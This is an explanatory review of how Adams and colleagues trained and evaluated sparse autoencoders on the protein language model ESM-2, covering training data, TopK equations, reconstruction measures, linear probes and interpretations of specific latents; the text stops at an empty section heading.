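# How Etowah Adams and colleagues trained and evaluated sparse autoencoders on the protein language model ESM-2

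## What the study asked and the background it needs

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from the sequences of proteins, much as the network behind a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict a protein's shape or function. But nobody specifies which patterns the models should learn, and it is hard to tell from the outside what they have learned. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what one widely used model, ESM-2, had learned. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite the numbers inside a larger network in a form that a person may be able to read.

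### How ESM-2 learns and what it carries from layer to layer

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each residue (one amino acid at one position). In masked training, a program hides some of the letters at random, and the network assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at the hidden positions. The program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct amino acid, and repeats this over millions of proteins. For example, the sample input in Microsoft's *facebook-esm2-t33-650m-ur50d*, a catalogue page for ESM-2, is the 76-letter sequence of the protein ubiquitin with the 21st letter hidden. The correct letter is D, for aspartic acid.

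Some other protein models predict each amino acid only from the ones before it. Masked training lets the network use the amino acids on both sides of the gap, which the review *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* considers an advantage. Neither method needs labels from biologists, but to predict well, the network has to learn regularities that reflect biology. For instance, two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so each helps predict the other. This probably explains why, as *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes, ESM-2's performance on the masked task predicts the quality of the structures derived from it, even though it was trained only on sequences.

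ESM-2 is a family of six models. Facebook's *ESM-2* model card lists sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Adams and colleagues studied the 650-million-parameter version, which, according to NVIDIA's *ESM-2* documentation, has 33 layers and accepts proteins of up to 1,022 residues.

This version represents each residue as a vector of 1,280 numbers. Each layer uses the vectors of the whole protein to compute an update for each residue, then adds it to that residue's existing vector. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. At the start, a residue's vector encodes little beyond its amino acid. As the layers mix in information from other positions, the same amino acid gets different vectors in different surroundings. A final step turns each residue's last vector into probabilities for the amino acids. According to the usage notes for InterProt, the study's software,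 the data has one row of 1,280 numbers per residue, plus two rows for markers at the start and end. Ubiquitin has 76 residues, so its data at layer 24 is a table of 78 rows and 1,280 columns.

### From neurons to latents

Such a table can rarely be interpreted by taking one column at a time and checking which residues give it a large value, because a single column, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated patterns. A hypothetical neuron might have large values at cysteines that bind zinc, at the first turn of a helix and in long runs of alanine. A biologist would then learn very little from a large value at some residue.

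The usual explanation is superposition. The network has more patterns to store than it has neurons, but only a few patterns apply at any one residue, so it can spread each pattern over many neurons and tolerate some interference. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for interpreting genetic variants, applies this explanation to protein models. Superposition is still an assumption about how networks store information, and *The Geometry of Concepts* presents it as one when it traces the motivation for SAEs to "sparse coding".

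If the assumption is right, it should be possible to separate the mixture. An autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that the code is traditionally shorter than the input, which forces compression. An SAE's code is longer than the input, but a constraint keeps nearly all of its entries at or close to zero for any given input. The hope is that the best way to rebuild many different vectors, each from a few active entries, is to give every recurring pattern its own entry.

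Adams and colleagues call these entries latents, and distinguish a latent from the biological concept it may represent. The distinction matters because training rewards the SAE only for reconstructing ESM-2's vectors accurately, so a latent need not be readable or match anything a biologist would recognise. Researchers have to check for this afterwards, by inspecting individual latents or using a statistical test.

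Researchers had already extracted readable latents from the language models GPT-4 and Claude, which gave reason to expect some success with ESM-2. Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2 in *InterPLM*, which Adams and colleagues describe as concurrent work. They found up to 2,548 latents per layer that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Adams and colleagues used a larger ESM-2 model and a different SAE training method. Neither team trained SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter version. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) aimed to do so because the structure predictor ESMFold uses that version.

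### What researchers already suspected

Before this study, the best-supported view was that ESM-2 works more like a lookup table than a simulation of physics. The main evidence comes from *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024).

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used 18 isoforms, variants of a protein that arise when a cell splices a gene's RNA differently. In each, splicing removes part of a folded region, so the remainder probably cannot hold its shape. ESMFold still tended to predict the original shape for the remainder, with high confidence. In a shortened myoglobin, this prediction left water-repelling residues exposed where two helices would normally cover them. A model that had learned how proteins fold should have done better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody has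 measured the structures of these isoforms in the laboratory.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a protein must be visible for ESM-2 to predict that two segments touch. They masked everything except two stretches of 11 residues, then uncovered the neighbouring residues step by step. For segments close together in the chain, half of the pairs regained their predicted contact once about 16 residues on each side were visible. For pairs more than 100 residues apart, this took about 30. Uncovering residues at random was roughly a third as effective. The predicted contact often returned all at once, as in one starch-binding protein where it was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and complete with 14.

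A protein family is a group of proteins with a common ancestor and, usually, similar sequences. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 does not need a separate model of each family and stores statistics about pairs of motifs (short recurring stretches of sequence), which different families may share. They did not rule out that ESM-2 also recognises whole folds, because a long enough visible stretch of sequence might be enough to identify the protein.

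Adams and colleagues went on to report that many latents respond mainly to one protein family. This and the earlier result can both be true, because a network can represent a protein's family and still rely on local motifs when it predicts a contact.

Other earlier work looked at attention, the mechanism by which a layer moves information between residues. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the high-confidence attention weights in such models connect residues that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% expected by chance. The same review warns that this correlation does not show that the model relies on structure. These studies are also limited because the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for, such as contacts or binding sites. Adams and colleagues make the same criticism of the common practice of testing models on downstream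 prediction tasks. They used SAEs partly because an SAE can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test for.

### Two aims

Adams and colleagues wanted to understand ESM-2 and also to learn about proteins from it, which they described as "studying the model to study the biology". Adams (2025) opened the announcement of the work on Bluesky on 10 February with the second aim, asking "Can we learn protein biology from a language model?"

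These aims set different standards of success. A latent that tracks some accident of the sequence databases is useful for understanding ESM-2 but not proteins. One latent in layer 28 may be such a case. It helps to predict that a protein sits in the cell membrane, and it responds mostly to runs of alanine, but no one has established why. Adams and colleagues suggest that it could reflect a bias in the training data, a shortcoming of the SAE or of ESM-2, or a mechanism that biologists have not yet discovered. Choosing between these explanations would take laboratory experiments, which their February 2025 preprint leaves to future work.

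### How the project came about

The code repository, InterProt (2024), dates from 30 August 2024. An early version of the project ran on computing resources from the Evolved 2024 hackathon, held that autumn, which brought together more than 200 researchers and engineers, according to Shah in *EVOLVED 2024*. In November 2024 the team shared an SAE for layer 24 on X, where people helped work out what its latents respond to. The team later retrained the SAE with slightly different settings, on a million sequences instead of 100,000. They kept the early version as the default on their website because of that outside help, but visitors can select the retrained one.

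Adams and colleagues posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 8 February 2025. They then presented the work at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and on 16 July they presented it as a spotlight poster at ICML, another machine learning conference. The ICML version contains experiments that the preprint lacks.

Etowah Adams, of Columbia University, and Liam Bai, of the company Ginkgo Bioworks, are joint first authors. They trained the SAEs, built the visualiser and interpreted the latents. According to the contributions statement, Adams led the characterisation of the latents and Bai led the probing experiments, which use latents to predict properties of proteins. Minji Lee wrote the code for the steering experiments and ran them. Steering means forcing a latent to a chosen value and observing how ESM-2's output changes. Yiyang Yu contributed to the training code. Mohammed AlQuraishi,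 also at Columbia, gave feedback on the experiments and the manuscript.

### Three databases and a guard against leakage

The study used three databases, one for sequences to train the SAEs on, one for well-described proteins to test them on, and one for labels of each protein's family.

Adams and colleagues trained on a million random sequences from UniRef50, all shorter than 1,022 residues. UniRef50 is a reduced version of UniProt, a large public collection of protein sequences. Public collections hold many near-copies of the same protein because laboratories sequence some organisms repeatedly. UniRef50 groups similar sequences into clusters and represents each cluster by one entry. According to *Universal principles of membrane protein assembly, composition and evolution*, each member must have at least 50% sequence identity to the longest sequence in its cluster and overlap with 80% of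 it. Sequence identity is the share of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same amino acid.

For testing, they used Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt in which expert curators review each record by hand. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe these records as summaries of what experiments have verified or computers have predicted about a protein. Swiss-Prot holds about 570,000 proteins, compared with some 245 million in the unreviewed part.

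The family labels came from InterPro, which collects "signatures" from about a dozen specialist databases. A signature is a statistical model of what the sequences in a family or domain have in common, and curators merge signatures that describe the same thing into one entry. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, count 45,899 entries in version 101.0, and 96.8% of Swiss-Prot proteins match at least one. Signatures are matched to a protein's sequence, which is also ESM-2's input, so a latent's agreement with an InterPro family is weaker evidence than agreement with a laboratory measurement of what the protein does.

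Clustering by identity is also useful in testing. If close relatives of the proteins used to tune a predictor appear in the test set, the predictor can score well by recognising near-copies, and its score is a poor measure of how well it handles unfamiliar proteins. This problem is called leakage, and *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models* warns that the common practice of splitting proteins at random probably overstates performance because of it. Adams and colleagues therefore clustered Swiss-Prot at 30% identity before splitting it at random, reasoning that the remaining sequences had little in common.

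As *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* points out, proteins with quite different sequences can share a fold, so a split by sequence identity alone may still leak structural information between the training and test sets. ESM-2's own training data also came from UniProt, so it probably included many of the test proteins or their relatives. This overlap hardly matters for the first aim, which is to find out what ESM-2 has learned. It would matter more to someone who wanted to rely on a latent for a newly found protein that resembles nothing in the databases.

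### Precision, recall and F1

To say how well a latent matches a family, one needs a score. Take an invented example in which a latent fires, meaning that it exceeds some chosen level, on 50 proteins. Of these, 40 belong to a family that has 60 members in the test set. Precision is the share of the latent's hits that are correct, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the family that the latent finds, 40 out of 60, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

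F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a latent needs both to be high to score well. Suppose the test set has 10,000 proteins and a latent fires on all of them, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.006. The ordinary average of the two would be about 0.50, but the F1 is 0.01. Accuracy would be an even worse measure, because a latent that never fires would be right about 99.4% of the proteins.

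Adams and colleagues call a latent family-specific if its F1 score is above 0.7. The latent in the example, with 10 false hits and 20 missed family members, would narrowly qualify.

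## Which layers, which autoencoder and how sparse

What an SAE can find in ESM-2 depends on the layer it is trained on, the number of latents, and how many of them can be active at once, all of which researchers choose before training.

### Training, one layer at a time

Adams and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied. They ran each protein through ESM-2 up to that layer and took the vector for each residue. The SAE turns each vector into latents, sets all but the largest to zero and rebuilds the vector from those that remain. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original, while ESM-2's weights stay fixed. The million training sequences each have fewer than 1,022 residues, so they supply at most about a billion vectors per layer.

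The SAE processes each residue's vector separately, so if a latent fires along a whole helix, each of those vectors must already carry some information about the helix. Adams and colleagues list as a limitation that the latents also depend on the training sequences, so a different set of proteins might have produced different latents.

In their February 2025 preprint, Adams and colleagues discuss SAEs for layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 of ESM-2's 33 layers. When they present individual latents that help to predict protein properties, they say they chose the layers mainly because some latents there were notable or easy to interpret. These examples are therefore hand-picked, and other layers may hold equally interesting ones. A name such as L28/2375 means latent 2375 of the SAE for layer 28. Each SAE's latents are numbered separately, so L8/2375 would be an unrelated latent.

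### The equations, with a small example

Two equations define the SAE, and a third gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is ESM-2's vector for one residue, and b_pre is a learned vector of the same length. The SAE subtracts b_pre at the start and adds it back at the end, so the latents only have to represent how x differs from this baseline. The encoder, W_enc, is a matrix with one row of 1,280 weights per latent. Multiplying it by x − b_pre gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero to give z, the list of latent values. The decoder, W_dec, has one column of 1,280 numbers per latent. The SAE multiplies each column by its latent's value, adds up the results and adds b_pre to get x̂, the rebuilt vector. The loss is the squared distance between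 x and x̂.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) uses the same two equations and specifies that TopK works on each position in the sequence separately, so every residue gets its own k latents.

As an invented example, consider an SAE with input vectors of three numbers, four latents and k = 2. If x = (3, 1.2, 1.5) and b_pre = (1, 1, 0), then x − b_pre = (2, 0.2, 1.5). If the encoder's rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), the four scores are 2, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.1. TopK keeps the two highest and sets the others to zero, which gives z = (2, 0, 1.5, 0).

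If the decoder's columns for the first and third latents are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 1.5)

The reconstruction differs from the input only in the middle number, by 0.2, so the loss is 0.04. With k = 1, the third latent would also be set to zero, x̂ would be (3, 1, 0), and the loss would rise to 2.29. A smaller k leaves fewer latents to interpret at each residue but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

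### Why TopK, and what it costs

Adams and colleagues say they chose TopK because it reconstructs better than other methods at the same level of sparsity and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly.

The older method adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values. This pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks those that stay active. For example, with a single latent z whose ideal value is a, and a decoder column of length 1, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too low by λ/2. TopK has no such penalty, so the latents it keeps can take whatever values best reconstruct the vector. With L1, researchers also learn how many latents are active only after training, and must try several values of λ to get the number they want. But the evidence that TopK reconstructs better came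 from language models trained on text, and the preprint does not compare TopK with L1 on ESM-2.

A fixed k also has drawbacks. Every residue gets the same number of latents, although one in an active site probably needs more than one in a featureless stretch. And a latent that never ranks among the k highest gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it can stay "dead" and never activate. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which applies TopK SAEs to the structure predictor ESMFold, periodically resets dead latents towards examples that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Adams and colleagues describe no such step in the preprint, where the reconstruction error is the whole loss, but they count dead latents when they classify the results.

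Adams and colleagues acknowledge feature absorption as a drawback. For example, an SAE might have one latent for helices in general and another for a particular helix in one enzyme family. Whenever the specific latent fires, the general one should fire too. But the SAE can leave the general latent off by including the general helix feature in the specific latent's decoder column. The reconstruction is just as good, and under TopK, another latent can take the freed place and reduce the error further.

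*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial data in which the correct answer is known. One feature occurred only with a more general one. The SAE learned a latent for the general feature that stayed off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder column became the sum of the two features' directions. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so better training would not remove it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines absorption as a general latent failing to fire on a non-negligible part of a more specific concept that it should include.

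In real language models, the gaps can look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), the SAE benchmark that Adams and colleagues cite on this point, gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on only 95% of them. The general latent is often still weakly active in the gaps, which makes absorption harder to spot.

This means that a helix latent's failure to fire is poor evidence for a biologist that a residue lies outside a helix. Adams and colleagues expected a generic helix latent but found several narrower ones, which fire, for instance, at the start of a helix or only when the helix is buried. Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could ESM-2 itself, if it stores helices by context. Adams and colleagues report no measurement of absorption that would help decide between the two explanations. *SAEBench* measures absorption using the first letters of words, which are always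 known. Amino acid identities are just as certain, so a similar test on ESM-2 seems feasible.

### The main setting and the released files

To compare layers, Adams and colleagues used 4,096 latents and k = 64. The expansion factor is 4,096 / 1,280 = 3.2, and about 1.6% of the latents are active at each residue. For ubiquitin, which has 76 residues, this gives a table of 311,296 entries, at most 4,864 of them nonzero. That is sparse, but fully explaining a single residue would still require interpreting 64 latents.

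The released weights file for the layer-24 SAE is 42 MB, according to the file listing *InterProt-ESM2-SAEs* on Liam Bai's account (liambai) at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This agrees with the width above. The encoder and decoder each hold 1,280 × 4,096 numbers, about 10.5 million together. At 4 bytes per number, they take up 41.9 million bytes, and b_pre adds only about 5,000 more. The file size cannot confirm k, because k is a rule applied to the scores and adds no weights.

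The early and retrained SAEs for layer 24 are easy to confuse. The retrained one has a file name ending in "sae4096", and the original has the same name with "100k" added. On the InterProt model card, the team recommends the retrained version, and it trained the SAEs for all other layers with the same configuration. The website, however, still shows the original by default.

Separate training runs generally number their latents differently, so latent 1,000 in one version probably has nothing to do with latent 1,000 in the other. Comparing the two versions also wouldn't isolate the benefit of more data, because the team changed some other settings, which the card does not specify.

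### Two sweeps at layer 24

To see how much their results depended on these settings, Adams and colleagues trained one series of SAEs with different values of k at a fixed width (the number of latents), and another with different widths and k fixed at 64. For each SAE they counted the family-specific latents and sorted all latents by activation pattern, such as firing at single residues or along a long stretch. SAEs with lower k or greater width had more family-specific latents.

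The preprint gives the SAE width in the k sweep as 8096, probably a typo for 8,192, which is a power of two and twice the 4,096 used in the layer comparison. Either width gives an expansion factor above 6. Because the SAEs in the k sweep were about twice as wide as those in the layer comparison, the sweep's results may not carry over exactly to the main setting.

Changing one setting at a time saves compute, but it cannot show whether the effect of k depends on the width. Both sweeps also used a single layer, although the number of family-specific latents varies substantially between layers.

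A larger gap is that the preprint reports only counts of latents for the sweeps, without the reconstruction error at each setting. An SAE with a very low k might have many family-specific latents and still lose much of what ESM-2 represents. In October 2025, a reader posted a public comment on the web annotation service Hypothesis (2025) asking for the errors across the sweep settings. The reader also asked at what point such results describe the SAEs more than ESM-2, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

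### Other teams' choices

Simon and Zou made almost the opposite choices in InterPLM. They used the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, and expanded its 320-dimensional vectors 32-fold, to 10,240 latents. Each SAE had about 6.6 million weights, nearly as many as the model itself. They trained SAEs on all six layers, using 5 million UniRef50 proteins and an L1 penalty to encourage sparsity.

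Because L1 gives no direct control over sparsity, they trained 20 SAEs per layer with different penalties and learning rates and kept the one whose latents best matched known concepts in Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to get readable latents, but it favours SAEs that reproduce existing annotations, a disadvantage when looking for unknown biology. It also makes a direct comparison with the TopK SAEs unfair, since Adams and colleagues describe no such selection.

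The InterPLM project later released SAEs for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which allow a closer comparison. According to InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, they have 10,240 latents, an expansion factor of 8, and cover layers 1, 9, 18, 24, 30 and 33. Researchers can therefore examine the same layer 24 vectors with either the 4,096 latents of Adams and colleagues' SAE or the 10,240 of InterPLM's. The project reports that these SAEs capture more known concepts than its SAEs for the 8-million-parameter model but take more computing power to use.

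By 2026, the research organisation Biohub had released SAEs for ESMC, a newer family of protein language models with up to 6 billion parameters. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the most heavily studied one is a TopK SAE at layer 60 with 16,384 latents and k = 64. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this SAE to predict what microbial enzymes do. They report that it expands vectors of 2,560 numbers.

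| SAEs | Model | Vector length | Latents | Expansion factor | Active per residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1,280 | 4,096 | 3.2 | 64 (1.6%) |
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 320 | 10,240 | 32 | varies (L1 penalty) |
| Biohub, most studied SAE | ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2,560 | 16,384 | 6.4 | 64 (0.4%) |

Biohub explains that a narrow SAE may have a single latent for all metal-binding sites, while a wider one may have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Adams and colleagues used 4,096 latents, which gave them fewer to inspect but probably merged some patterns that a wider SAE would separate. A wider SAE can also split a pattern that a biologist would rather keep whole, so no width is right for every purpose. Biohub released SAEs for every combination of five widths,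 from 8,192 to 131,072, and six values of k, from 16 to 512. Comparing them can show how width and k interact, which the two sweeps at layer 24 could not.

Researchers also use different values of k. *Structure, Not Sequence* uses k = 16, both for ESMFold and for the ESM-2 layers that feed it, to balance reconstruction against sparsity. That gives a quarter as many latents to interpret at each residue as k = 64, but they can capture less detail.

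Biohub chose layer 60 because it is about 75% of the way through the model, and Biohub found in tests that vectors from that depth were often the most useful for a range of prediction tasks. Layer 24 of ESM-2 is at a similar depth, 73%. But usefulness for prediction is only one criterion, and a single deep layer cannot show how a pattern develops from layer 4 to layer 28.

Like Adams and colleagues, Biohub trained this SAE on the residual stream. It trained others on the output of one component within each layer, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. Those SAEs isolate what the component contributes at that layer. An SAE on the residual stream captures more than one component's contribution, but a latent at layer 24 may represent something that ESM-2 computed many layers earlier.

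## What the autoencoders preserve: reconstruction, downstream loss and linear probes

An SAE can have readable latents and still lose much of the information in ESM-2's vectors, in which case the latents would be weak evidence about ESM-2. Researchers can check for this by measuring the error in the SAE's reconstructed vectors, or how much worse ESM-2 predicts when it uses those vectors (the downstream loss). They can also train linear probes, simple models that predict a protein property from the latents. In their February 2025 preprint, Adams and colleagues report results only for the probes.

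### Reconstruction error and downstream loss

Reconstruction error is the easiest of these measures to obtain because training already computes it. But it measures only the size of the difference between ESM-2's vectors and the SAE's reconstructions. Suppose ESM-2's vectors have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. An SAE that keeps the first direction and drops the second misses only 1% of the variance, but the omission is serious if ESM-2's later layers need the second direction to predict which residues touch.

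To measure the downstream loss, researchers run ESM-2 up to the SAE's layer, replace the original vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, and run the remaining layers to get a prediction. They then compute the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. Guessing evenly among the twenty amino acids gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.00.

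As an invented example, suppose the loss is 2.4 with the real vectors and 2.5 with the rebuilt ones, and that it rises to 2.9 when the researcher removes the layer's output by setting it to zero. The downstream loss is then 0.1. The share of loss recovered compares this with the damage done by removing the layer's output:

share recovered = (2.9 − 2.5) / (2.9 − 2.4) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%

The share depends heavily on the loss after the removal. If the removal had raised the loss to 4.4, the same SAE would score 95%, although ESM-2 would predict no better with it. The plain difference in loss is therefore worth reporting too.

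Some SAEs fail this test completely. One example, described in Hugging Face's *progen2 large L24 SAE k10*, is an SAE for another protein language model, ProGen2-large. About 10 of its 10,240 latents are active at each residue. When its reconstructions replace the model's activations, ProGen2-large's loss is 2.99, about the same as for uniform guessing, and the share of loss recovered is 0%. The true share may be lower, because the software reports negative values as zero. This failure doesn't show up in the count of dead latents, which is only two.

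### The missing figures

Neither the February preprint nor the front page of the InterProt code repository gives reconstruction error or downstream loss for any layer or setting. Adams and colleagues revised the preprint in June, but the revision probably lacks the error values too. A reader asked for them on Hypothesis in October 2025 and was probably looking at a later version, because the figure numbers in the comment do not match the February one. The SAE weights are public, so anyone with a suitable computer could calculate the missing values.

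Probes on the SAE latents did about as well as probes on ESM-2's own vectors, but this doesn't show that the SAEs reconstruct those vectors well. The probes take the latents as input, before the decoder is applied. If someone shuffled the decoder's columns after training, the reconstructed vectors would be useless, but every probe would score the same as before.

### The same tests on a larger ESM-2

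Parsan, Yang and Yang measured the downstream loss for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced the vectors at layer 18, halfway through the model, with SAE reconstructions and tested the model on 10,000 held-out UniRef50 proteins. With fewer than 10 active latents per residue, the loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0, which leaves the model close to guessing or worse. Above about 100 active latents, the increase approached zero for TopK SAEs but was larger for SAEs with an L1 penalty. These results on ESM-2 support Adams and colleagues' choice of TopK.

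Adams and colleagues used k = 64, which lies between these two ranges, so it is hard to tell from this curve how well their SAEs would do. Parsan and colleagues used more latents (20,480, an expansion factor of 8) and ten times as many training proteins, both of which probably help reconstruction.

In their second test, Parsan and colleagues used ESMFold, which normally takes in vectors from every layer of ESM-2. They kept only the vectors from the last layer, 36, and then replaced these with the SAE's reconstructions. They measured the error as the root-mean-square distance between the backbone atoms in the predicted and experimental structures, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).

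| Input to ESMFold | Average error |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 Å |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 Å |
| SAE reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 Å |
| No ESM-2 vectors | 15.1 Å |

The SAE recovers about 98% of what layer 36 contributes, calculated with the same formula as for the loss. However, the test covers only 17 proteins. Parsan and colleagues left out long proteins and those on which ESMFold's error exceeded 10 Å, so the sample favours proteins whose structures ESMFold predicts well.

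The predictions made with the SAE also differed from those made with the real layer 36 by 3.1 Å on average, with a spread of 4.4 Å. This difference is about as large as ESMFold's own error, though Parsan and colleagues read it as confirmation that the SAE preserves structural information. The SAE seems to have preserved average accuracy better than individual predictions, which matter more to someone who wants to explain a particular prediction.

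### What the study's own autoencoders miss

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) made a more direct check in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, using the SAEs that Adams and colleagues had released. They built on Zhang and colleagues' finding that uncovering masked residues can cause sudden jumps in contact prediction. For DNA topoisomerase 2, a yeast enzyme, uncovering four more residues raised the score for contacts between two distant segments from 0.06 to 0.86, where 1 is the score with nothing masked. For MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, uncovering two more raised it from 0.02 to 0.58.

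Nainani and colleagues split each vector into the part the SAE rebuilds and the remainder it misses. One layer at a time, they reset all the latents to their values from before the jump and kept only the remainder from after it. If the SAE had captured everything that matters for the contact, the score should have dropped back to its starting value.

| Protein | Before the jump | After the jump | Remainder only, layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
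|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topoisomerase 2 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| MetXA | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.16 | not reported |

At layer 8, the remainder alone kept about two thirds of the jump for topoisomerase 2 and about 40% for MetXA. At layer 12, it kept less than 5% for topoisomerase 2. So these SAEs can miss information that ESM-2 uses, and the amount varies a lot between layers.

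This evidence comes from two heavily masked proteins, which Nainani and colleagues chose because they show the jump. It also doesn't replace the missing downstream loss, because they added the remainder back to the reconstructions to maintain ESM-2's performance. Their results therefore don't show how well ESM-2 would predict from the reconstructions alone.

### Four probing tasks

A linear probe multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Adams and colleagues trained one probe on ESM-2's vectors and another on the SAE's latents for each task, at a range of layers. If the second probe does as well as the first, the latents have kept the information a linear model needs for that task.

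| Task | Data | Separation of training and test proteins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure: is a residue in a helix, in a strand or in neither? | TAPE, a benchmark for protein models | 25% sequence identity | Accuracy |
| Subcellular localization: where in the cell is the protein? | Eukaryotic proteins from UniProt | By homology (common ancestry) | Accuracy |
| Thermostability: at what temperature does the protein melt? | 48,000 proteins from 13 species | Clusters at 25% sequence identity | Spearman correlation |
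| Expression: can hamster cells make the protein? | 2,165 human secreted proteins | 40% sequence identity | Accuracy |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here the predicted and the measured order of melting temperatures, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The cells in the last task are Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which drug companies commonly use to produce therapeutic proteins.

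The secondary structure task has a label for every residue, so the probe can use each residue's latents directly. The other tasks have one label per protein, so Adams and colleagues used mean-pooling, which averages each latent over the whole sequence. For the regression probes, they used a separate validation set to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

The SAE probes scored about as well as the ESM-2 probes on all four tasks and across all layers. On secondary structure, the SAE probes did better in most layers. The preprint plots the scores as curves but doesn't give the numbers.

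### Which latents the probes relied on

The advantage of an SAE probe is that a researcher can look up the latents with the largest weights. For secondary structure at layer 16, the top helix latents fire almost only on helices. At layer 4, where the probe does worse, the top helix latent is L4/2624, which detects the amino acid proline. Proline disrupts the hydrogen bonds that hold a helix together and often sits at the ends of helices, so it is a weak clue to where they are. Adams and colleagues conclude that the early layers have no general helix feature yet. The top latent for residues in neither a helix nor a strand is a similarly weak clue, since it fires at the start of the chain, which is disordered in many proteins.

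The localization probe at layer 28 gave the clearest matches with known biology. Latent L28/2375 fires on a type of nuclear localization signal, a stretch of sequence that gets a protein imported into the nucleus. The signal generally has an arginine or lysine, then 10 to 12 residues of any kind, then lysine, arginine, any residue and lysine. The latent fires at both ends of the signal, even when the length between them varies. L28/1541 fires where the cell cuts off the signal peptide, a short sequence at the start of a protein that directs it out of the cell. Two other latents fire along the signal peptide itself, and L28/3277 fires on the equivalent signal for mitochondria. Adams and colleagues point out that if nuclear localization signals had been unknown, researchers could have used this probe to form the hypothesis that they exist, and then tested it.

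The linear probes for thermostability rely mostly on how often each amino acid occurs in a protein. At layer 24, the latents with the most positive weights detect arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and those with the most negative weights detect glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. Biologists already knew that heat-stable proteins tend to contain little glutamine. The top latent at layer 8, L8/2064, fires mainly on water-repelling residues in the protein's core, which are important for stability. Adams and colleagues think this reliance on simple statistics explains why larger models do no better on the task.

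Mean-pooling may have contributed to this result. If a latent has the value 1 at every glutamine and 0 elsewhere, its average over a protein is the share of residues that are glutamine. A latent with the value 10 at a single important residue and 0 elsewhere averages only 0.025 in a protein of 400 residues. Pooling therefore favours latents that are active at many residues. Nainani and colleagues had the same dilution problem when they matched latents to protein domains, and averaged only the top 1% of residues instead. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that mean-pooling has known shortcomings and that other methods might link latents more strongly to function.

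In the probe for expression in CHO cells, many latents were hard to interpret. The latent that most strongly predicts failure to express activates on a binding site for ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Adams and colleagues suggest that such proteins may disrupt the host cell's metabolism, but this is only a guess. The probe has 4,096 weights and fewer than 2,165 training proteins, so many sets of weights would fit the data equally well, and the choice among them depends on regularisation. A different sample of proteins might well make another latent the strongest predictor.

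Adams and colleagues also used the localization probe to find L28/3154, the unexplained latent for runs of alanine. They warn that they can only recognise what biologists already know, and that some of their interpretations may be incomplete or wrong.

### How far the probe results go

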